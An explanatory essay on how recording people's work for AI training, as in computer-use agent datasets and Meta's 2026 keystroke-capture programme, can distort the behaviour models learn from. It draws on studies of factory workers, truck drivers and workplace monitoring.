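# How making work legible to machines changes the human behaviour AI learns from

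## How recorded work becomes training data, and three ways recording can change it

Work is legible to machines when someone has recorded it in a form that software can store, compare and learn from. Factories, warehouses, call centres and offices have kept such records for decades, mostly to pay, schedule and supervise people. In the 2020s, developers also began training AI systems on these records so that the systems could do some of the work. Meta, for example, records its employees' computer use for this purpose. People who know they are being recorded may work more carefully than usual, withhold some of what they know, or pick up habits that outlast the recording. A model trained on the records learns the recorded behaviour, whether or not recording changed it. Evidence on how large these changes are, and whether anyone can measure or undo them, is spread across sociology, management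 research and machine learning.

### An expense claim, from screen to agent

An employee comes back from a two-day trip with a hotel bill, two taxi receipts and the bill for a client dinner. She opens the finance system in her browser, starts a claim, uploads the receipts and types the amounts. She isn't sure whether the dinner belongs under "travel meals" or "client entertainment", so she asks a colleague in a chat window. She enters a cost code from memory, writes "client visit" as the purpose and presses submit. The claim takes her eleven minutes, including two spent on an unrelated email.

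*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that could capture all of this. It runs in the background on a personal computer and saves the screen video, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons and fields used by assistive software such as screen readers. A typical task can produce thousands of low-level events, too many to train on, so a set of rules reduces mouse movements to the start and end points of clicks and drags, and joins separate keystrokes into one string of text. The expense claim becomes perhaps twenty lines, each recording an action such as clicking a button or typing "184.50".

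Each action also needs a screenshot from before it happened. A screenshot from the moment of the click would reveal the answer, because the cursor is already on the right button. Wang and colleagues therefore go back to the point before the mouse began to move and take the last frame that looks different. The result is a written instruction, such as "file the expenses for the Leeds trip", followed by a chain of pairs, each made of a state (the screenshot) and an action. A model trained on many such chains learns to predict the next action from the instruction and everything so far, or P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ). The finished agent receives a screenshot, predicts an action, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it predicts "terminate".

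The clicks and screenshots don't record the employee's reasons. When Wang and colleagues trained a model without these reasons, using only the pairs of screenshots and actions from about 27,000 recorded tasks, it completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. They then had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write reasoning for every step, covering what is on the screen, what the last action changed and what to do next. In their tests, this addition accounted for an important part of the later gains. But the "thoughts" in the training set are a language model's guess at why a person might have clicked there. The employee may avoid "travel meals" because an auditor once made trouble over it, while the generated reason will probably be more ordinary. Know-how like this, which a person can use but has not written down and may be unable to, is called tacit knowledge.

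The demonstrators in that project were recruits who had signed consent forms and knew they were showing a computer how to do things. Other projects use recordings of people who were busy with something else. For *Trace2Policy* (2026), a program passively recorded two expert auditors at work and used markers such as waybill numbers to split the recording into tasks. A model that reads both images and text then turned each task into a record of which systems the auditor consulted, what they noticed and how they reasoned. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) starts from everyday computer use, where work on an expense claim may overlap with an unrelated email, and sorts the activity into tasks, each with an objective and a procedure. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) uses public screen-recorded tutorials, which have no log of clicks, so trained models infer from the video when an action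 happened and what it was.

A record can also guide an agent without further training. The agent in *UI-Mate* (2026) receives a past demonstration, split into subtasks, while it works, and moves on to the next subtask once the screen shows that the current one is complete. The agent can then copy one employee's way of filing claims directly, rather than an average of how she and her colleagues do it.

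### What the training methods assume about people

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded human actions, treating what the person did as the right answer for that screen. This assumes that the action was worth copying and that the screen showed what the person was acting on. The cost code typed from memory breaks the second assumption because nothing in the screenshot explains it, so the model can only memorise the code or invent one. Recording hundreds of employees reduces the effect of one careless person, but it does not help if they all change their behaviour in the same direction because they know about the recorder.

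Preference data are records of which of two or more outputs a person judged better. Here the agent prepares the claim in two ways and the employee, or a paid rater, picks one. Developers fit a reward model, which scores outputs, to many such choices, and then train the agent to produce outputs that score highly. This is useful because people can often recognise good work that they could not produce or describe. But people may choose for reasons other than quality. A rater paid by the item may prefer the shorter claim because it is quicker to check, and an employee whose manager sees the ratings may prefer the stricter one. Developers who train on these choices are still assuming that they reflect judgments of quality. Some preference data are also a by-product of ordinary work. Each time the employee accepts or overwrites a suggested category, the log records a preference, whether or not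 she thought about it.

### Legibility, capture, reactivity and performativity

The expense form had changed the employee's work long before anyone recorded her screen. Philip Agre described how this happens in *Surveillance and capture* (1994). He called the familiar way of thinking about privacy the surveillance model, which relies on images of watching and comes from experience of secret police. He contrasted it with a "capture" model, which relies on metaphors of language and comes from applied computing, where designers reorganise human activities so that computers can track them in real time.

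In *Changing Places*, Agre (2001) later split capture into five stages, using library lending as an example. An analyst reduces the activity to elements such as patrons, books, checking out and returning. The analyst then writes a grammar, which sets the order in which those actions may occur. The institution imposes the grammar, for instance with a theft detector and a guard at the door. Bar codes and scanners then record each action. Finally, people use the accumulated records for other purposes, such as marketing and evaluating performance. An expense form has much the same history. Someone decided that a claim consists of an amount, a category, a cost code and a purpose, and that nobody gets paid without all four. The dinner was recorded as "client entertainment" because the form had a box for that and none for a dinner held partly to apologise for a late delivery. Datafication is the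 general name for turning an activity into data, usually by deciding in advance which parts of it count.

Screen recording films whatever happens and leaves a model to find the structure afterwards. That seems to avoid Agre's scheme, but he doubted that systems relying on rough cues in this way could stay in the background once their choices mattered to people. One such system was a public display that tracked the heads of passers-by and treated a glance as a sign of interest in the topic on show. Its builders noticed that people wanted clearer cues about which behaviour did what so that they could control the display, which meant that a glance was turning into a command. An employee who learns that her pauses count as evidence of difficulty is in a similar position.

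The term "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he used it for states' efforts to arrange their populations in ways that made it easier to tax them, conscript them and prevent revolt. Early modern officials recorded the revenue from a forest's timber, but not its fodder, its medicinal bark or the villagers' grazing. Scott compares such records to "abridged maps" backed by state power. A land register drawn up for taxation helps to create the system of ownership it describes, because the law enforces its categories. An employer has less power than a state. It can require workers to fill in a form, but it can hardly stop them from asking a colleague how to do it.

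Scott's account of work-to-rule strikes shows why that informal help matters for training data. In such a strike, employees follow only the written rules, and production nearly stops because it depends on improvisations that no rulebook contains. An agent trained only on the formal steps of a job would work to rule all the time. Suchman (1983) used a case of office work to make the related argument that staff produce orderly procedure through their work, rather than carrying out a sequence that already exists. The employee likewise had to make an untidy dinner fit the finance system to produce a tidy claim.

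Scott and Agre say less about what people do once they know the score. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined this in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), a study of American law schools and the magazine rankings that applicants read. Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by being observed, measured or scored. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some steered students with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking left out of its calculation at the time. Espeland and Sauder describe two mechanisms. A ranking can be self-fulfilling, when a small and perhaps accidental difference in rank changes who applies and so becomes a real difference. It also puts unlike schools on a single scale, which draws attention to whatever the scale includes. Someone who had only the published scores would see the same rise whether a school had attracted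 different students with scholarships or had mostly just changed which students were counted.

Performativity is the capacity of a model, measure or theory to change the thing it describes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who developed the idea for finance, wrote in *Is Economics Performative?* (2006) that to call economics performative is to argue that "it does things" and does not just describe a reality it leaves unchanged. Unal, Polillo and colleagues (2025), in *The modes of performativity*, found 6,741 publications that use the term, in fields from geography to gender studies. MacKenzie's narrower distinctions, which Mäki (2013) sets out in *Performativity*, are easier to apply to a particular case. Performativity is "generic" when people merely use a model, "effective" when their use of it has some effect, and "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when use makes the world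 more like the model. MacKenzie's example of the last type is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. Traders used the formula, and their trading helped to produce prices that it described well.

The opposite case is counterperformativity, where using a model makes the world less like it. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford apply the term only when using the model actively undermines its assumptions, not whenever a model fits badly.

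All of these can happen to expense claims. Suppose the finance department trains a model on past claims and uses it to suggest categories. If everyone ignores the suggestions, the use is only generic. If staff accept them without reading, dinners end up in the categories the model predicted, and its measured accuracy rises although nobody has improved it. Suppose the model has also learned that claims under £50 rarely contain errors, and the department stops reviewing them. Employees find out and split larger bills into claims under £50. The errors move into the small claims, and the model's assumption fails because the department acted on it. Retraining the model on the new claims creates a feedback loop, in which a model influences behaviour and then learns from it. Computer scientists study such loops as performative prediction.

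Mäki objects to calling a pricing formula "performative". The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the term for utterances that are themselves actions, such as saying "I promise". An employee who clicks "I certify that these expenses are genuine" performs an act in Austin's sense. A pricing formula, however, has effects only because people learn of it, believe it and act on it, so Mäki would keep the word for the cases Austin had in mind. The broader usage will probably persist, but the distinction matters in practice. An influence that works through people's beliefs depends on what they know, so a researcher can in principle look for it by comparing people who know about a model or a recorder with people who don't.

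### Reactivity, selection and lasting change

Reactivity is one of three ways recording can affect the work or the data. The second is selection, where the recorded work differs from the work done because some of it is never recorded. The third is lasting change, where habits, skills or preferences stay changed after the recording or scoring stops.

In the expense log, reactivity would look like diligence. The employee would open the policy page she normally skips, leave the email for later, and write three sentences when "client visit" would have been enough.

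Selection would leave some work out of the record, with or without a visible gap. She might pause the recorder before opening the hotel bill, or file the awkward claim from her phone. Keeping knowledge or activity out of the record on purpose is withholding, but selection can also happen without people intending it. Developers select too. Wang and colleagues asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected those with fewer than five, so a quick claim for one taxi might never have qualified. In *Trace2Policy*, 79 of the 555 recordings of the auditors failed to yield a usable record. If those were the messiest audits, the resulting policy came from an easier workload than the auditors had. The developers kept all 555 for evaluation, so they have a way to check. Privacy protection also removes material. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* advises developers to consider redacting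 screenshots and keystrokes before processing, and leaves the effect on quality to future work.

Recording can also cause lasting change. After a year of suggested categories, the employee might have stopped asking her colleague and forgotten the rule. She would then file claims the same way when the recorder is off as she does when it is on.

An invented example shows how hard these changes are to tell apart. Suppose the log holds 90 claims, and the employee asks her colleague about a category in 10 of them. Before recording began, she asked in one claim out of five, but the log does not go back that far.

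- With selection, she filed 100 claims and asked in 20 of them, but paused the recorder for 10 of those 20 because the questions were embarrassing.
- With reactivity, she filed 90 claims, all recorded. Unrecorded, she would have asked in 18. In eight she kept quiet so as not to look unsure.
- With lasting change, she also filed 90, and has learned to manage with fewer questions. She will go on asking in one claim out of nine after the recorder has gone.

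The log is the same in every case. The finance system's own count of claims, 100 or 90, would reveal the selection, but a count can't distinguish reactivity from lasting change. That requires observing what she does after the recording stops, and ideally what similar unrecorded employees do, since she might have changed anyway. The log gives an estimate of P(a | s, recorded), the probability of an action given a screen and a running recorder. Reactivity is the difference between this and P(a | s, unrecorded), which can't be observed for a single claim because nobody files the same claim both with and without recording.

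The log alone contains some hints. If a cost code appears in a field but no earlier screen showed it, something happened out of view. If the employee's behaviour drifts over the first few weeks, she may be getting used to the recorder, or only getting better at the software. Selection is the most likely of the three to leave a visible trace, but that trace is an unexplained gap, which looks the same whether she hid a trick of the trade or took a coffee break.

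The remedies differ too. If an analyst learns that half of the claims with questions are missing, and the missing ones resemble the rest, counting each recorded claim with a question twice restores the right proportion. Under reactivity, the same correction would be guesswork, because the analyst cannot tell from the log which eight claims would have had a question. Under lasting change, the log accurately shows how she now works, so there may be nothing to correct.

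### Choosing a baseline

A record is distorted if the behaviour it captures differs from some baseline. There are at least three possible baselines: what people do when nobody observes them, what they would endorse on reflection, and what the deployed system needs.

In the earlier log, the employee reads the policy page every time and writes three careful sentences. The log distorts her usual behaviour, because when unobserved she guesses the category and types two words for the purpose. But if asked to think about it, she may well say that checking is right and guessing is lazy, in which case the log is closer to her own standard than her usual behaviour is. The log also suits a company that wants an agent to file claims correctly. It would mislead the same company if used to estimate how long claims normally take or to train a fraud detector to recognise ordinary claims, because both uses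 need records of the guesses and two-word purposes.

Unobserved behaviour has the advantage of being a matter of fact, and an experiment can approximate it by concealing or removing the recorder. But some activities have no unobserved form. An expense claim is already a report to somebody, and people recorded the tutorials in *VideoAgentTrek* for viewers. Where Agre's kind of capture has been in use for years, people may no longer behave as they did before it.

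Reflective endorsement has a different problem. Finding out what people endorse means asking them, which is another form of observation, and they may give the respectable answer. Employees and employers will also endorse different things. An employee who waited six weeks for her last reimbursement may think, on reflection, that splitting a bill to get it approved quickly is fair.

Builders mostly judge recorded work by what the system needs, though they often don't call this a baseline. Wang and colleagues dropped the usual demand for flawless demonstrations, arguing that mistakes can teach an agent to notice and correct its own, provided someone can identify them. They then had a model check each recorded step and left out of training the ones it judged incorrect or redundant, meaning unnecessary for completing the task. An employee who scrolls back up to check the total before she submits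 a claim does nothing to move it along, so a filter like this could remove the habit that a cautious finance department would most like to copy. What a system needs also depends on who deploys it and for what. A company that collects a log for a filing agent and later reuses it for a fraud detector has to judge the same clicks again.

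## Monitored factory workers and truck drivers

To learn what people do when nobody observes them, a researcher has to watch without their knowledge. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) placed three Chinese-born students as ordinary recruits on the assembly lines of a plant in southern China, then the second largest mobile phone factory in the world. Only the general manager and the heads of personnel and operations knew who they were. The students slept in the factory dormitories, worked shifts of up to twelve hours, and spent their breaks in an isolated office dictating what they had seen.

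Neither Bernstein nor the researchers who have studied truck drivers and electronic monitoring in general trained an AI system on the work they measured. But Bernstein's study comes unusually close to showing what a recording of the work would have contained.

### Methods hidden from managers

The factory's managers wanted to see everything so they could spot a good method on one line and copy it to the others. The floors were open for the length of several football fields, and the colour of a worker's hat showed their rank and job. Whiteboards displayed each line's hourly output.

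For many tasks, co-workers taught the students both the official procedure posted at the station, for use when a manager or customer was near, and a faster one. Some operators, for instance, fitted metal covers with barcode stickers onto circuit boards. The official procedure required them to peel off one sticker, fit one cover, return the board to its rack, and later take every board out again to scan it. When no outsider was watching, they scanned the whole roll of stickers first, stuck them onto covers lying in trays of 64, and only then picked up the boards. One student estimated that the stickers went on at least four times as fast this way.

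Operators had many other tricks like these. They cut the fingertips off their gloves, or checked two phones at once. One student counted 17 people working at 13 stations meant for one person each. When an important visitor came, a colleague led the extra workers to a rest area. On one line, the person who filled in the whiteboard wrote 240 devices for every hour without looking at the computer's count. The open floor made all this easier, because operators could see people in coloured hats coming from a long way off.

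Workers earned a flat rate per shift, so pay does not explain the secrecy. They told the students that managers would blame any problem on the unofficial method, and that explaining an improvement was harder than hiding it. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and a training coordinator with nine years at the factory said of the workers' ideas, "We don't have the kind of data they want". Bernstein noticed that output fell when supervisors watched a line. He called this a reverse Hawthorne effect, because the Hawthorne effect is the idea that people work harder because someone is studying them.

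### Curtains around the lines

Ten months later Bernstein went back to run an experiment. He first planned to make the lines more visible, but then engineers hung a curtain between two of them, and an operator told one of his new undercover students that the workers could get much more done with curtains all the way round. To test her idea instead, he picked two of the 16 lines at random, each with a day crew and a night crew, and curtains enclosed them for the next five months.

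Before the curtains were put up, the lines chosen to get them made 216.0 defect-free devices an hour and the others made 219.1. Afterwards, the curtained lines made 240.0 and the open lines made 218.2. Allowing for the small fall on the open lines, the curtained lines gained (240.0 − 216.0) − (218.2 − 219.1) = 24.9 devices an hour, or about 11.5%.

Bernstein describes the improvement as up to 10–15%. Some of his models, which allow for fixed differences between the lines, estimate an increase of only 14.5 devices an hour, or about 7%. His most cautious check, which reduces each line's data to one average before the curtains and one after, estimates an increase of 21.2 devices an hour. Its standard error is 9.6, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 40. The evidence that output rose is fairly strong, but the size of the increase is much less certain, especially since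 only two lines were behind curtains.

He also tried to rule out the possibility that the workers sped up because they felt special. The night crews believed the curtains were there for the day shift, yet output rose at night too. This check is useful but imperfect, because whole crews swapped between days and nights roughly once a month.

The curtains let workers try new ideas as well as use tricks they already had. Operators credited the gain about equally to quick fixes when something went wrong, to trying out new ideas, and to freedom from interruptions and from the effort of hiding. In the first week, the students listed 16 innovations the workers were testing. On one line, the supervisor's assistant had operators copy down the English error messages they couldn't read, got an engineering manager to translate them, and posted the translations beside the computer. Before that, the operators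 had to stop and wait for an engineer, even when the message only said to try again.

Workers on the open lines hid some of the better methods. Others had not yet been developed because nobody could experiment with managers looking on, so correcting the record afterwards by reweighting the footage would not recover them.

### What a camera would have recorded

If the factory had filmed the open lines to train an assembly robot, and the operators had treated the camera like a visiting manager, the footage would have shown full pairs of gloves and boards scanned one by one. A model trained to imitate it would have learned the slower method. Nothing would have looked wrong, because somebody completed every task on screen. The extra workers would have been missing from the footage because they were sitting in the rest area. The same minute of footage could therefore have been distorted by both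 reactivity, in the use of gloves, and selection, in the absence of the extra workers.

Operators could keep up the official method while a manager visited, but perhaps not for a whole shift in front of a camera. One trainer told a student that they would do it the inspector's way while things were quiet and go back to their own way when they got busy. The footage would probably have mixed the two methods according to workload. A robot trained on that mixture might learn to use the efficient method only when boards were piling up.

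The factory had one record that the workers did not alter, the computer's count of finished devices. An analyst could have timed the official method on video and checked whether it was fast enough to produce that count. A mismatch would have shown that something was missing, but not what. The whiteboards would not have helped, because when the curtains went up, the crews moved the boards outside, kept writing smooth figures on them, and put the true count on screens inside.

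Here the recorded work would have been worse than the unrecorded work, at least measured by defect-free output. This is the opposite of the common worry that recorded workers will look better than they are. A customer who insists on gloves might still prefer the recorded work.

### Truck drivers and the logging mandate

Federal rules have limited the hours of interstate truckers in the United States since the 1930s. According to *‘Data Driven’ Review*, a review of a book by Karen Levy, drivers, their employers and their customers have been getting round those rules ever since. Congress passed a law in 2012 that makes long-haul drivers record their working time on an electronic logging device, which plugs into the truck's engine. This requirement took partial effect in 2017 and full effect in 2019. It left the limits unchanged and mainly made them harder to evade. The Department of Transportation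 expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year.

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) uses data from about four million roadside inspections to study how truck drivers responded to federally mandated monitoring devices. It explains their response through offence displacement, the idea from criminology that people may commit a different offence when one becomes harder to get away with. The University of Arkansas' summary of the study, *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, reports that drivers complied much more with the hours rules, but that many turned to speeding and other unsafe practices to cover more miles in the hours they had, which may have raised the total number of crashes. The effect on crashes is the least certain of these findings because many other things affect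 crashes.

A driver might speed to finish a trip within the legal driving hours. In an invented case, a driver has ten hours of legal driving left and 620 miles to go. At 60 miles an hour, the trip takes ten hours and twenty minutes. The driver could leave the extra twenty minutes out of a paper logbook, but with the device running must either stop short or average 62 miles an hour. With only nine hours left, the driver would have to average about 69.

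Levy, a researcher at Cornell University, heard from many drivers while working on her book, *Data Driven*. In an interview for Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, she said that many of them see the industry's real problems as low pay and "detention time", the hours a driver spends waiting at a warehouse to load or unload. Phenomenal World (2022), introducing her book, attributes the decline of a once well-paid and highly organised workforce to deregulation and union-busting since the 1970s. Electronic logging devices made one way of coping with low pay and waiting harder, but they left other ways available and did not address the problems themselves.

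Speeding was "unmeasured" only in that the hours rules did not cover it. Roadside inspectors could still catch it, which is how Scott and colleagues found the displacement. Someone with only the hours logs would have seen a workforce becoming more law-abiding.

The factory workers put on a performance and dropped it when the visitor left, but the truck drivers changed how they actually drove. A system trained on their driving after the mandate would learn an accurate picture of real work, though of more hurried work, and a better recorder would not fix this.

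Companies have since gone further than the law requires. The devices have other functions, and LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes the government's mandate as the backbone for companies' own surveillance. A company could use such a system to penalise speeding, but drivers would still have the same deadlines and pay.

### Average effects of electronic monitoring

A Chinese phone factory and American trucking are only two settings. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 independent samples. It expressed each result as a correlation with monitoring, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

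| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |

These are small numbers. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress. Counterproductive behaviour includes wasting a company's resources, working less than agreed and humiliating colleagues. The figure for it comes from reports by workers or their co-workers, nearly all in studies outside the laboratory. Employers with more misconduct may install more monitoring, which would produce a positive correlation even if monitoring caused none of the misconduct.

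The studies behind the first row mostly measured performance by things like speed, correct entries or ratings of call-centre agents, so they don't show that monitored people work normally. A factory line that reached the same daily total by a different method would count as showing no effect, although a camera would have recorded different work. Scott and colleagues found large changes in opposite directions, which could cancel out in a single performance score.

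Siegel and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance varies across studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, so monitoring probably raises performance slightly in some workplaces and lowers it slightly in others. The correlation with stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it did not. Bernstein himself cites research by Mas and Moretti in which supermarket cashiers worked faster within sight of a more productive colleague. A 2019 review by Ravid and colleagues describes monitoring as "not a psychological construct but a method". Employers can use the same camera to coach workers or threaten them, and there is little reason to expect both uses to have the same effect.

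### How common monitoring is

For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the results. About 90% of the American managers said their firms had software for monitoring workers. The share averaged 67% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 32% in Japan.

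The definition behind these figures is broad enough to include a program that only records working time, even if it doesn't use AI or process the data it collects. European firms were less likely to have tools that record conversations, location or health than tools that record hours, speed or completed tasks. The survey asked which tools firms have, so it doesn't show how many employees the software covers.

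Workers' own answers give lower figures. In a survey of more than 70,000 workers in all 27 EU countries, 37% said that employers use AI and other tools to monitor working hours (European Commission, 2025). Most of this monitoring produces timesheets and activity counts, which are very different from the screen recordings that can train an agent. But many of the people whom developers might record have already been measured at work, and perhaps have habits for dealing with it.

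### Getting used to being watched

A common objection is that people behave more carefully for a week, then forget about the recorder and go back to normal. If so, a developer could discard the first few weeks of data and train on the rest.

The reply is plausible where the change comes from self-consciousness, but much weaker where the record has consequences. A driver who has forgotten about the logging device still runs out of legal hours. The factory workers had time to get used to being visible, in some cases years, but they learned to hide more efficiently, posting lookouts and training newcomers. When a customer came, everyone on a line put on full gloves, and when the customer left, they went back to their old way of wearing them. Each visit set off the reaction again, so it would have been slow to wear off.

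Some indirect evidence comes from the first of two field studies in *The Invisible Eye?*, in which employees did better on measures of call quality when their assessments were closer together. The effect of each check may fade, in which case people who expect behaviour to return to normal are partly right, but the return lasts only until the next check. A recorder that runs all day and is never mentioned might lose its effect in a way that regular assessments do not. However, the study found only an association, and managers may have had other reasons for assessing some people more often.

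Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in laboratory experiments, which can be as short as five minutes of putting wooden pegs in a box. In field studies, where people usually live with monitoring for much longer, the correlation was 0.16. If stress simply wore off, one would expect the opposite. But a real job also has real consequences, and most of the field studies compared existing groups or relied on surveys, so the difference may have nothing to do with time. In *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025), Siegel, König and Jörg also found more stress among more heavily monitored blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations. They surveyed each person once, so their study can't show whether the stress was rising or fading.

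The curtain experiment followed the same workplace for the longest time. The curtained lines kept their lead for the full five months, so the benefit of privacy was more than a brief burst of enthusiasm. The experiment never tested whether taking the curtains down would bring back the old behaviour, because the factory was entering its busiest season and its managers did not want to disturb the lines. By the time the test was possible, products were changing, and fewer than half of the operators returned after the Chinese New Year holiday.

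## Meta's recording of employees' computer use

Unlike the phone factory and the trucking companies, Meta recorded work in order to teach a machine to do it. It started in April 2026 with software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), and the programme ran for about two months. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaked memos and from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. These sources provide good evidence of what managers announced, but little evidence of what employees did at their desks.

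### From launch to suspension

*Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the launch on 21 April. Meta was installing the software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. The software ran only in listed applications and websites. Paul and Sterling, writing for Reuters, put the number at more than 200, and RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* names Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, GitHub and Slack among them.

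In its announcement, Meta said it was recording employees' computer use because AI models were good at coding but still poor at ordinary tasks like choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. It told staff they could help just by doing their daily work. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a more ambitious memo from Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, who imagined agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta promised not to use the recordings in performance reviews.

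When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that there was no way to do so on a company laptop. In May, employees began a petition against the programme, and more than 1,800 eventually signed it. In early June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI lab, partly relented and let staff pause the recorder for up to 30 minutes at a time. Some could also apply for a full exemption.

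The recordings were then found to be accessible to the whole company. According to Kasriel, as reported in Ticong (2026), *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, Meta discovered the problem on 18 June and dealt with it within four hours, but the first fix did not last. An internal security notice on 22 June put the number of exposed database tables at 45,000. These held data including private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta suspended the programme the same day and said it had no indication so far that employees had accessed the data improperly.

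The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. The company had not said whether it had trained a model on the recordings.

### What employees did, and what they feared

Some employees avoided being recorded. A WIRED report from May, which a forum user called ataraxya reposted, describes staff who delayed installing the software and put up with a persistent notification. heise online's *After protests* adds that some repeatedly ignored the request for their consent, and that others found a way to disable the program in their device settings. Employees began withholding data in these ways before Meta offered a pause button.

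Nobody has published a count of the people who did any of this, and the number of petition signatures isn't a reliable estimate. Meta laid off about 8,000 people that spring, roughly a tenth of its workforce, which implies that it had around 80,000 employees before the cuts and that a little over 2% of them signed. But people who signed could still be recorded, and some people quietly delayed installation because they were reluctant to sign. The true share of employees missing from the recordings could be well above or well below 2%.

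It is less clear that employees avoided personal tasks on their work computers. Bosworth advised worried staff that it might be best not to check personal email there. Some may have taken the advice, but no report shows that they did. If they moved their private email to their phones, the recordings would lose little that an agent needs to learn office work. There are also no figures on how often employees used the pause button.

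Employees' fears are much better documented. They worried that the tool would pick up passwords, immigration papers and card details, and that Meta would use the data to replace them. One employee examined the tool's log files with the help of an AI model and concluded that it also collected code changes, copied text, web addresses and the times when computers went to sleep. She argued that this data was enough to build a complete model of how an office worker does a job. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer detailed questions about them, and her post later disappeared.

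These fears make reactivity plausible, and almost everyone at Meta must have known about the recorder, since nearly 20,000 people saw one engineer's post attacking it. But no one has published a comparison of how staff worked before and after the launch. Even Meta would have trouble isolating the recorder's effect, because it announced the layoffs in the same week that news of the recorder broke, began notifying the people affected in May, and moved thousands of others into new AI teams. An employee who wrote unusually careful messages that spring may have been worried about losing her job rather than about being recorded.

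### What a pause button removes

Selection is easier to reason about, because simple arithmetic shows what a pause button can do to a record. In an invented case, sensitive tasks take up 10% of everyone's working time. Employees pause the recorder for 80% of the time they spend on those tasks, and for 5% of the time they spend on everything else. In a 40-hour week, that gives:

| Type of task | Hours worked | Hours paused | Hours recorded | Share of the record |
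|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.3% |
| Other | 36 | 1.8 | 34.2 | 97.7% |
| All | 40 | 5 | 35 | 100% |

The record is missing only an eighth of the week, but sensitive work has shrunk from 10% of the work to 0.8/35, or about 2.3%, of the record. If a model were trained on this record, sensitive work's share of the training data would be less than a quarter of its share of the job.

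An analyst who knew the pause rates could correct the proportions by weighting the recorded hours. Employees left the recorder on for only a fifth of their sensitive work, so each recorded hour of it gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Other recorded hours get a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The weighted record then contains 4 sensitive hours and 36 others, matching the hours actually worked.

Correcting the recordings requires knowing what people were doing when they pressed pause. Suppose the system logs only that they paused for five hours a week. A different workforce, which spends just 55 minutes a week on sensitive tasks and pauses for an eighth of the time on every kind of task, would have the same pause total. It would also produce the same 48 minutes of recorded sensitive work and 34.2 hours of other work. Its recordings would need no correction, but they would look the same as the first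 workforce's, which need heavy correction.

Logging pauses by task is awkward, though, because an employee who pauses the recording to write to a doctor or draft a complaint about her manager will not want to choose "medical" or "complaint" from a menu first. The software could note which application was open without saving its contents. That would help with a payroll system, where most work is sensitive, but would hardly help with email.

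Even with a perfect log of pauses, the 48 minutes of sensitive work that stay in the record are the minutes people didn't mind sharing. A manager might leave the recorder running while writing a routine performance note but pause it before writing a dismissal letter. Counting the routine note five times corrects the amount of sensitive work, but the dismissal letter is still missing, and any mistakes in the note are also counted five times.

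Recording resumed automatically when Meta's 30-minute pause ended, so someone who wanted to keep a 50-minute task private would need to pause twice. If they forgot the second pause, the last 20 minutes would be recorded without the beginning. Imitation learning trains a model to predict each action from the instruction and the earlier steps, so a fragment like this is worse than a shorter recording of a whole task. Heise online also reports that Meta planned to summarise activities rather than keep the exact words people typed, which would protect privacy but remove some of what a model might copy.

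Pausing can have affected only a small part of Meta's data, because the option to pause existed for at most about three of the roughly nine weeks of collection. For the rest of that time, the choice was closer to all or nothing. Anyone who never installed the software is absent from the data, so they have no pauses to count.

### Exempt staff and missing countries

Pausing reduces the recorded data on some tasks, whereas an exemption removes all of a person's work. According to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, exemptions were available to remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handle sensitive information, and people who can't easily keep a laptop plugged in. The petition, shared by Hacker News user reasonableklout, also alleges that executives had their own opt-out from the start.

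Weighting can't restore work that is never recorded. To extend the invented case, suppose payroll specialists who do nothing else account for half of all the sensitive hours, and the company exempts them. Then 2 of every 40 hours worked can't be recorded. If everyone else pauses as before, sensitive work falls to about 1.2% of the recording. Correct weights would raise that to 2 hours in 38, or 5.3%, about half of its real share. The analyst could give the remaining sensitive hours even more weight, but they come from people who handle such matters occasionally, and specialists probably work differently.

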